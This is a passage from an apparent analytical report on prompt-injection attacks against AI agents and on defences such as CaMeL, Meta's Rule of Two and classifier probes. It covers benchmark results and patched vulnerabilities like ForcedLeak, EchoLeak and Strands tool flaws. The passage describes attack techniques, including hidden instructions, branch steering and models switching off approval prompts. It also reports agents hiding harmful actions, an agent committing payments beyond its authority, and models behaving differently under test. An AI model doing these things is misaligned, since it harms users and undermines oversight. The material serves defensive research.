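Meta applies the rule to an email bot, and each permitted pair produces a different product.

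| Properties kept | Change to the email assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| A and C | It has no access to private data | Most of the reason for having it |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unsupervised mail to new contacts |

The last option keeps most of the assistant's value and would have protected the bank statements. An injection could still make it write a false summary, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes that the rule does not prevent. The first option might not stop the worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated, because it spread through each victim's contacts and could have arrived from a trusted sender. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, for use until models can reliably detect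 and refuse injections.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

Another approach, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), splits the agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name. For example, it can have the application display "email summary 1" without receiving the summary itself.

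This gives a limited guarantee, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out formally. Because the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, but the plan then uses that answer. If the plan is to draft a reply and send it, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into the draft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that such a reply could carry new injections to the user's colleagues.

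CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this problem by tracking where every value came from. Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "Send my March bank statement to my accountant. Her address is in her last email." CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

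```
statement = find_file("March bank statement")
message   = latest_email(sender="accountant")
address   = quarantined_model("Find her address", message)
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code in the application, runs the program. At the third line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. If an attacker has sent an email posing as the accountant, the address may be the attacker's.

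3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it inherits that email's untrusted status. The statement carries a tag that marks it as private.

4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A typical policy allows the message only if the recipient is already known and trusted. The attacker's address fails the check, so the application blocks the message or asks the user.

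The original attack would have failed even sooner, because a program written to summarise unread mail would contain no file search or outgoing message, and nothing in the stranger's email could add them. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's tokens, they do not grant access by themselves, but they serve a similar purpose, because the system no longer has to guess whose authority is behind a value.

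### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested. It also lost the most tasks on four of the five models.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much each half of the design contributes. They ran CaMeL with the policy checks off and then on, using the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. The last column leaves out the attacked runs that did not finish.

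| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models alone stopped almost every attack. Turning on the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, which seems a large loss for little added security. The benchmark favors the separation, though, because in about two thirds of the pairings the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An attacker who knew the design would try to corrupt a value that the plan was already going to use. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks with falsified data succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without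 policies and 23.1% with them, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent.

The policies made so little difference there because CaMeL's code lost the tags when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool return. Garby and colleagues found other errors in the tracking. For example, suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if the account balance is below a threshold. When the balance is high, the second instruction never runs, so the interpreter never tags the variable as private, even though its value reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. Anyone who relies on the application to contain the model's errors also relies on code like this being correct.

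Some of the lost tasks may be due to CaMeL's particular policies. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose security properties they established with computer-checked proofs. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, its planner can declare that a certain outside value is acceptable for a certain action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The gap between 75% and 37.5% is large, though these percentages are rough because they come from only 16 tasks.

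The loss in task completion also seems to shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This makes sense because the planner has to write code for tool returns it has not seen, and stronger models are better at that. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks were fixed and that adaptive ones might succeed more often.

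Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the data and a third sent the message, and all three ran CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. As with Hardy's compiler, each part worked as designed but the combination was insecure. They fixed this in the application by adding a separate channel for outside data and an interpreter that keeps such data out of the instructions. No attack in the benchmark succeeded after that, but the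 change lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, while a call to an email tool always means the same thing. An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before each action, but CaMeL does not let its planner do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the whole program in advance, with a branch for each situation it might meet. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model then answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches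 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

The protection left the agent useful but much less reliable. Without it, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. With it, the agent completed 31 of those tasks on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but a user would benefit from the extra attempts only if something could identify a successful one. Performance depended mainly on the planning model, so it may have improved with newer models.

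An attacker cannot add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan, like most plans for browsing the web, included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a rule about sending email has no equivalent for a click at certain coordinates. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but versions of the attack got past both.

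### When the application asks the user

Several of these designs rely on the user when they reach their limits. The Rule of Two requires supervision when an agent needs all three properties, and CaMeL can prompt the user about an unfamiliar recipient. Willison worries that people who see such prompts all the time will start approving everything. He points out that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when tired from jet lag. Meta likewise lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way a design that follows its rule could fail.

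Neither measures how often this happens, but if it is common, the argument from foreseeable error applies to approval prompts as well as to models. A developer who asks for approval dozens of times a day should expect some wrong answers and cannot simply blame the user for them. OpenAI recommends reserving approvals for consequential actions and showing the reviewer the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. It also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less controlled products.

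An automatic check could reduce the number of questions, but it would have to tell an attack from ordinary use of outside information. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines safeguards that estimate how strongly outside text influenced an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. An attacker's account number would also arrive in a tool return, but here the user chose the recipient. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one necessary detail from the user's request into a legitimate tool return. The same authorised action scored as more like an attack every time. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. In another test, adding a monitor that reasons about influential text cut successful attacks from 16% to zero, but also cut completed tasks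 from 60% to 28%.

### Attacks that stay within the permissions

An agent can also exceed the user's request while staying within its limits on tools and amounts. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. This example has no attacker, but an attacker could use an injected instruction to request the same payment. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

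Limiting an agent's permissions is harder when the user leaves the task open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified both the action and its details. The rate was 63.9% when the agent had to look up details, such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when outside text determined the action itself, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Progent and two similar defences kept the rate at or below 11% in all three groups. On many of the open-ended tasks, Progent did this by allowing only tools that read information, which would also stop the agent from completing any to-do item that required a change.

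The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. When Garby and colleagues stopped the planner from accepting outside values in advance, this attack failed, but so did honest requests to pay a bill from a file. They report that CaMeL's developers also consider this attack out of scope for their system. The permission is hard to call excessive here, because the user wanted the agent to pay what the file said. The application could check the payee against a list of known accounts, but a genuine new supplier would also fail that check, and the user would have to decide.

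## What changes when only the model, or only the application, is changed

Published tests show that replacing the model can reduce successful attacks even when the application stays the same, and that better application safeguards can reduce them even when the model stays the same. The reduction is often tenfold or more. Each result is what we would expect if the flaw were in the part that was changed, so the tests can't settle whether the model or the application is at fault. They can show which change prevents more attacks in a given setting.

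A controlled comparison changes one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, which uses an adaptive attacker and is based on a study of 14 models. Most published figures come from tests that varied more than one thing.

### Two chances that multiply

Some invented numbers show how the two repairs relate. Suppose that *N* injected instructions reach an email assistant in a year. Let *p* be the chance that the model obeys one, and *q* the chance that obeying it does damage, given the assistant's permissions and safeguards. The expected number of harmful events is

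$$H = N \times p \times q$$

If the assistant receives 10,000 injected instructions a year, obeys 1% of them, and half of those it obeys do damage, its users suffer 50 harmful events a year. A new model that obeys only 0.1% of the instructions reduces this to five. Keeping the old model but narrowing its permissions until only 5% of obeyed instructions do damage also reduces it to five. Doing both reduces it to one event every two years.

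The two repairs differ in practice, although they play the same role in the formula. A better model lowers *p* in every product that uses it, while narrower permissions lower *q* in only one. No training method has brought *p* to zero, but a developer can make *q* exactly zero for a particular harm. For example, an assistant that has no way to send mail cannot leak anything by mail.

The two chances also affect each other. A better model will probably reject the crude attacks first. The attacks it still obeys may be those that look most like ordinary requests, and a safeguard is also likely to let those through. The number of attacks, *N*, depends on the attackers, who can send more if each attempt takes almost no effort.

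Most benchmarks measure roughly *p* alone. The agent already has the tool that the attack needs, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it, so *q* is close to one by design. These benchmarks can rank models, but they can't show how much a developer would gain by removing the tool.

### The same attacks on different models

The largest test of this kind is the Gray Swan competition mentioned earlier. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. An attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

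Each scenario fixed the user's task, the tools and where the attacker's text went, so most of this seventeenfold difference must come from the models. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people. General ability explains little of the difference. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (*r* = −0.31, not statistically significant), and Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more. This is good evidence that the tendency to follow injected instructions is a property of the weights, and that some makers have reduced it much further than others.

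The headline rates understate how often the models took the harmful action because they exclude cases where the model didn't hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in roughly 16% of attempts and then hid it in about half of those cases. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from submissions. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

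A newer Gray Swan benchmark tests later models against a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the benchmark's builders chose because they worked on several models. Testers ran the Claude models without additional safeguards, so comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 isolates the effect of changing the model. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. With a single attempt, the chances were 0.5% and 0.2%.

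Other companies' models did much worse. The best of them, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%, barely lower than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the less capable GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. This comparison isolates the model less well, because testers reached these models through their makers' public services, which may add safeguards. Such safeguards would lower the rivals' rates, however, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

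Familiarity with the attacks might explain some of it. Gray Swan gives each participating lab the competition attacks that targeted its own models and those that targeted open models. If a lab trains on these, its next model may resist that style of attack better than it resists injections in general.

The measured rate depends on the test as well as the model. In September, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% on this version, more than twice the figure from July. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. A figure such as 2.0% therefore describes a model's performance against a particular set of attacks, and tracking progress requires comparing models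 within one version of the benchmark.

More recent releases continue the trend. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in the small Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

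The exception probably concerns text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers should handle through prompts and harness patterns. This reading would fit the earlier point about labels, because pasted text arrives under the user's tag, and training a model to distrust tool returns doesn't teach it to distrust text with that tag. It would also mean that new weights introduced a problem and Anthropic asked application developers to handle it.

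Companies other than Anthropic have published few figures. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on the model's connections to outside services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since said more about GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when attacked through the chat but failed more often when attacked through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Comparisons across companies therefore rest largely on Gray Swan's benchmark, which Anthropic helped build.

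### From one attempt to two hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that is ten times as resistant cuts this to 18%, but 2,000 attempts bring it back to about 87%. This is why Willison complains that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade.

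Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers on an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. The next table makes the same comparison for other tests. In the last two rows, the reported figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

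| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success because *p* is an average over scenarios that differ. If 2% of attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average is 1%, and the formula predicts an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The actual chance is 98% in the first scenario and zero in the second, which averages to 49%.

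The computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme example of how much a model's resistance can depend on the task and surroundings, even when the weights stay the same. The attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The published average of 0.54% matches neither the success rate in that scenario nor the zero rate in the other thirteen. It also doesn't help developers determine which of these scenarios their own product resembles, which is what they need to know.

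The formula can also err in the opposite direction. It keeps *p* constant, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, and participants did not run out of ideas even against the strongest models.

### The same model in different settings

Anthropic tests its models in several kinds of application, so the same model can be compared across them. VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding setting. In a graphical setting, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so the difference between them may be three scenarios.

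The Opus 5 card gives fuller results for four models. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect each tool return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Model | Coding | Coding with probes | Computer use | Computer use with probes | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
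|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

No single number could express how vulnerable Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5 is. With the same weights, Mythos 5 followed an attacker's instructions in one coding attempt out of 220 and in almost one browser attempt out of three. Sonnet 5 was much more resistant than Mythos 5 in the browser but less resistant in computer use.

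But the settings differ in more than the application. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, produced the coding and computer-use attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Professional testers produced the browser attacks, with ten attempts per scenario, and Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent was sure to see the attack. The browser figures may therefore be higher because the attacks were better, so comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

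A single setting can change how often attacks succeed. Developers can turn extended reasoning on or off for some models, which changes how the model works through a task but not its weights. In coding, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time with reasoning and 17.44% without it. In the browser, they succeeded more often with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%), so turning it on would not have worked as a general precaution.

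### Which change does more

In the same table, changing the application protected the browser agent far more than changing the model did. When the agent runs Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeed. Replacing the model with Opus 5 and changing nothing else cuts this by a factor of about 8.5, to 3.70%. Keeping Opus 4.8 and turning on auto mode cuts it by a factor of about 400, to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

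In coding, the result is reversed. Changing the model reduced the rate from 7.03% to 0.56%, a factor of about 13, while adding probes to the old model reduced it to 2.09%, a factor of about three. In computer use, the new model again reduced the rate by a factor of 13, while probes removed less than a third of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8. An obvious explanation is that auto mode, which also checks actions, is a stronger safeguard than probes alone. The card gives no figures for auto mode in the other two settings.

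The test may also overstate the gain from the new model. In the coding test, Shade optimised its attacks on an earlier set of models and then used them on the latest ones. Attacks often succeed less when transferred to a stronger model. Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, on Claude Opus 4.5, and none succeeded. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker who had optimised directly against Opus 5 might have succeeded more than 0.56% of the time.

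Probes removed about 70% of successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 but less than a tenth of those on Mythos 5. The value of *q* in the formula therefore depended on which model the safeguard was protecting. One would expect this if some models follow only the attacks that look most innocent, although the counts for Mythos 5 are small (about 36 successes in 8,000 attempts without probes and 33 with them).

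The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zeros in the last column as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. The software matters, because attacks succeeded against the model without safeguards in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. The 1,290 attempts don't reduce this uncertainty much, because the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent tests.

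### Safeguards that come with the model

Auto mode is hard to classify in this dispute. It lies outside the model's weights, so it belongs to the application. But the company that makes the model also makes auto mode and reports both results in the same document, so a reader could easily credit the model with a result that the weights did not produce.

Product names add to the confusion between model and application. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. The product sold as "Fable 5.2" is therefore a set of weights plus a set of classifiers.

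With the previous version, Fable 5.1, even the weights varied, because Anthropic could pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocked it. These safeguards were not designed to stop injections, but they were running during the September benchmark because Anthropic now requires external testers to leave them on. Opus 4.8 took over about half of the coding runs and 23% of all runs. The switch made little difference to the outcome, as attackers succeeded once in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 took over and four times in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. But the 1.0% figure for Fable 5.1 measures a service that used two models, and nobody could reproduce it from the weights of Fable 5.1 alone.

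Someone who blames the model can reasonably count a classifier that the maker runs on every request as part of the model, even if it is separate from the weights. The maker knows how its model fails and can build the classifier to match. The developer buys the two together and can no more remove the classifier than retrain the weights. This argument is weaker for auto mode, which Anthropic offers in some of its own products. A developer who builds a different browser agent on Opus 4.8 can't assume that auto mode will protect it, and the agent may be much closer to 31.5% than to 0.08%.

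Where a defense acts still matters for explaining an attack. The probes act after the harness delivers the text and before the model responds, and the second classifier acts after the model makes a tool call and before the call runs. Neither stops the model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction once it has read it. When the second classifier blocks a call, the application contains an error the model has already made. The 400-fold improvement in the browser therefore supports the people who blame the application, even though a model company produced it.

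Auto mode only partly supports David C and Willison's position. They recommend limits enforced by ordinary code, whereas auto mode relies on classifiers, which estimate whether something looks dangerous and are sometimes wrong. Attackers can search for the classifiers' mistakes as they do for the model's, and the formula for repeated attempts applies to classifiers too.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. If both layers missed the same attacks, 5% would get through, twenty times as many. A forged approval like those in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment might get past both, since the text doesn't look like a command and the resulting action looks authorised. The browser results cover only the two layers together, so they can't show how far the layers'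 misses overlap.

Published rates would be more useful if each came with a note of which weights, reasoning setting and safeguards were in use, and whether a second model could step in. An early chart for Anthropic's Chrome extension, in the company's account of its injection defences, came close to this. It showed four models, each alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones, so a reader could see the effect of changing either the model or the safeguards.

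### From a test to a product

The tests supply the attacks themselves, so none of these rates is the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack. Estimating that would require knowing how many injected instructions reach the product. The 31.5% figure is especially easy to misread because Anthropic measured it in the harness of Claude Cowork, one of its products, with the safeguards switched off. Cowork customers always have at least the probes.

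Test attackers also have advantages that real ones usually lack. In the competition, they could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which tool call to trigger. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant has to guess both, and repeated attempts may draw attention. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The bound doesn't cover attackers who build up to the harmful request over several exchanges, or attacks that no participant thought of. A fixed benchmark also misses unanticipated attacks by design. Even a low rate can mean many victims. If a product has a million users and each is exposed to one injection a month, a model that follows 0.1% of injections would follow about 1,000 a month.

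A success rate also counts all successful attacks equally. In one competition scenario the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, and in others it inserts a backdoor into a company's code. Two products could have the same rate while one risks an inconvenience and the other a serious breach. The worst possible harm depends mainly on the agent's permissions, which the scenario's designers chose.

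The tables also don't show how much the protection interferes with ordinary tasks, because they give the share of attacks that succeeded but not the share of ordinary tasks that each configuration completed. Auto mode would reach a 0% attack success rate if it blocked every tool call. There is no reason to think it does anything like that, but the drop in task completion with CaMeL shows why the completion rate matters.

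Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the general behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit did not measure resistance to injections, but injection tests may be easy to recognise because they tend to put a suspicious instruction in an otherwise tidy mailbox. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test would obey injected instructions more often in a real mailbox.

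## What was changed when known flaws were repaired

In every case below where the details of the repair are public, the vendor changed part of the application, such as a network rule, a setting or the code that builds the model's input. Vendors did this even when the people who found the flaw put much of the blame on the model.

That pattern is weaker evidence about where the flaws lay than it may seem. A company that builds on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, so it patches its own software. Software patches are also more likely to appear in public vulnerability records, because those records list affected and fixed versions, and a change to the weights of a model behind an online service may not be recorded this way. The cases are better evidence of how much each repair fixed, since several products needed another patch for a similar flaw within weeks or months.

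### Closing the way out

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, that let an attacker hide instructions in Web-to-Lead, a form prospective customers use to send in their details. When Agentforce later processed the submission, it followed the hidden instructions along with the legitimate ones. It looked up sensitive records and sent the data out in a request for an image on a domain the attacker controlled (The Hacker News, 2025).

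Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the domains that its pages may contact, should have stopped the last step. But one domain on the list had expired, so anyone could buy it. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying that this created "a trusted exfiltration channel".

Noma's diagnosis covered both layers, citing weak checks on the model's input, overly permissive behaviour by the model, and the gap in the policy. It described the model as "a straightforward execution engine" that could not tell data from instructions. The published repairs, however, all concern where data can go. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The block took effect on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt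 Injection*.

Recovering the domain stopped data from leaving through that domain, but would have done nothing about another expired domain on the list. Blocking untrusted addresses protects against many more attacks, because it works whatever the injected text says and whichever model is running. But neither change makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions. In the earlier formula, Salesforce lowered *q*, the chance that obeying an injection does damage, for one kind of damage. If an agent also has permission to edit customer records, an injection could still make it edit them wrongly.

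EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a similar leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker only had to send one email, and the user did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then got around a filter that removes links from the assistant's output. The model followed the attacker's instructions, and the application's safeguards failed both before and after it did so. A second layer of defence helps less when an attacker can design one message to get past both layers, as EchoLeak's finders did.

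Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, as Information Security Buzz reports. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This kind of repair gives outsiders no new version to compare with the old one. Microsoft might have retrained the classifier, tightened the rule on links, changed the model, or done all three. Unless the company explains the change, outsiders would have to attack the product again to find out whether it stopped the whole class of attack or only the route in the report.

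### Settings that the model could change

Strands Agents Tools is Amazon's open-source package of tools for agents. Its `shell` tool runs operating-system commands, and its `python_repl` tool runs Python code. Both ask the operator for approval before they run anything, but both also had a setting that skipped approval, and the model could turn that setting on.

In `shell`, the setting was one of the inputs the tool offered to the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains that an injected instruction could make the agent request a command and skip the approval in the same call. Version 0.8.0 fixed this in early August. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) reported the same kind of bypass in `python_repl`. This time `batch`, a tool that runs several other tools in one call, passed the setting along as an extra input, so only agents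 that had both tools were at risk.

The application's role in such an attack is hard to defend. The approval prompt is meant to catch the model's errors, but the model's output determined whether the prompt appeared.

Since version 0.8.5, `python_repl` has read the setting only from the operator's environment (the configuration of the machine that runs the agent), so a tool call can no longer supply it, even if an injection persuades the model to try. The change should barely affect users, because an agent can do its work without being able to skip approval. Some risk remains because a user may approve a harmful program without reading it, and an operator may turn approval off. AWS recommends that people who can't upgrade yet keep `python_repl` away from any agent that processes untrusted content.

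The `shell` repair closed one route and the `python_repl` repair closed another, but two more flaws followed. In *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days*, Callahan (2026) traces four flaws in the package to a single cause: the tools let the model control settings that security depended on.

| Published (2026) | Tool | What the model could control | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
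| 15 July | `elasticsearch_memory` | The address of the database server | Collect the operator's access key |
| 31 July | `http_request` | The proxy that relays web requests | Collect a credential reserved for approved sites |
| 3 August | `shell` | Whether to ask for approval | Run any command |
| 6 August | Three memory tools | The label that keeps customers' data apart | Read, change or delete another customer's data |
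| 25 August | `python_repl`, through `batch` | Whether to ask for approval | Run any Python code |
| 28 October | `environment` | Whether to hide secrets | Read passwords and keys |

Callahan finds the same repair in the first four cases. Amazon's developers had the setting's value fixed when the tool is created and removed the setting from the inputs that the model can fill in. The `python_repl` case suggests that hiding a setting from the model is not enough if the tool's code will still accept it from another tool. Going through the tools one by one took fifteen weeks, but a general rule in the harness barring security settings from tool calls would have covered all six cases.

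Callahan concludes that "the attack surface is not the model" but the systems it controls. That is right about the memory tools, where the attacker could be a legitimate user of a shared service whose prompt named another customer's label. Training a model to rank users above tool outputs would not help, because the request came from a user and only the application could determine which data belonged to whom. But the conclusion goes too far for attacks that begin with a stranger's text, because a model that ignored the text would never have touched the settings.

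To deal with the October flaw, users had to install version 0.8.6 and also replace any credentials that the agent might already have revealed, because updating the software does not invalidate stolen keys.

MoviePilot, an open-source program whose agent reads web pages and torrent listings, has the same mistake as Amazon's package. It checks commands against a list of dangerous ones, but the model could skip that check by marking a command as confirmed. An injected instruction could tell the agent to run a dangerous command and mark it as confirmed. GCVE's public listing *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a record of this flaw from October 2026, which lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and no fixed version.

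### Text that reached the model unchecked

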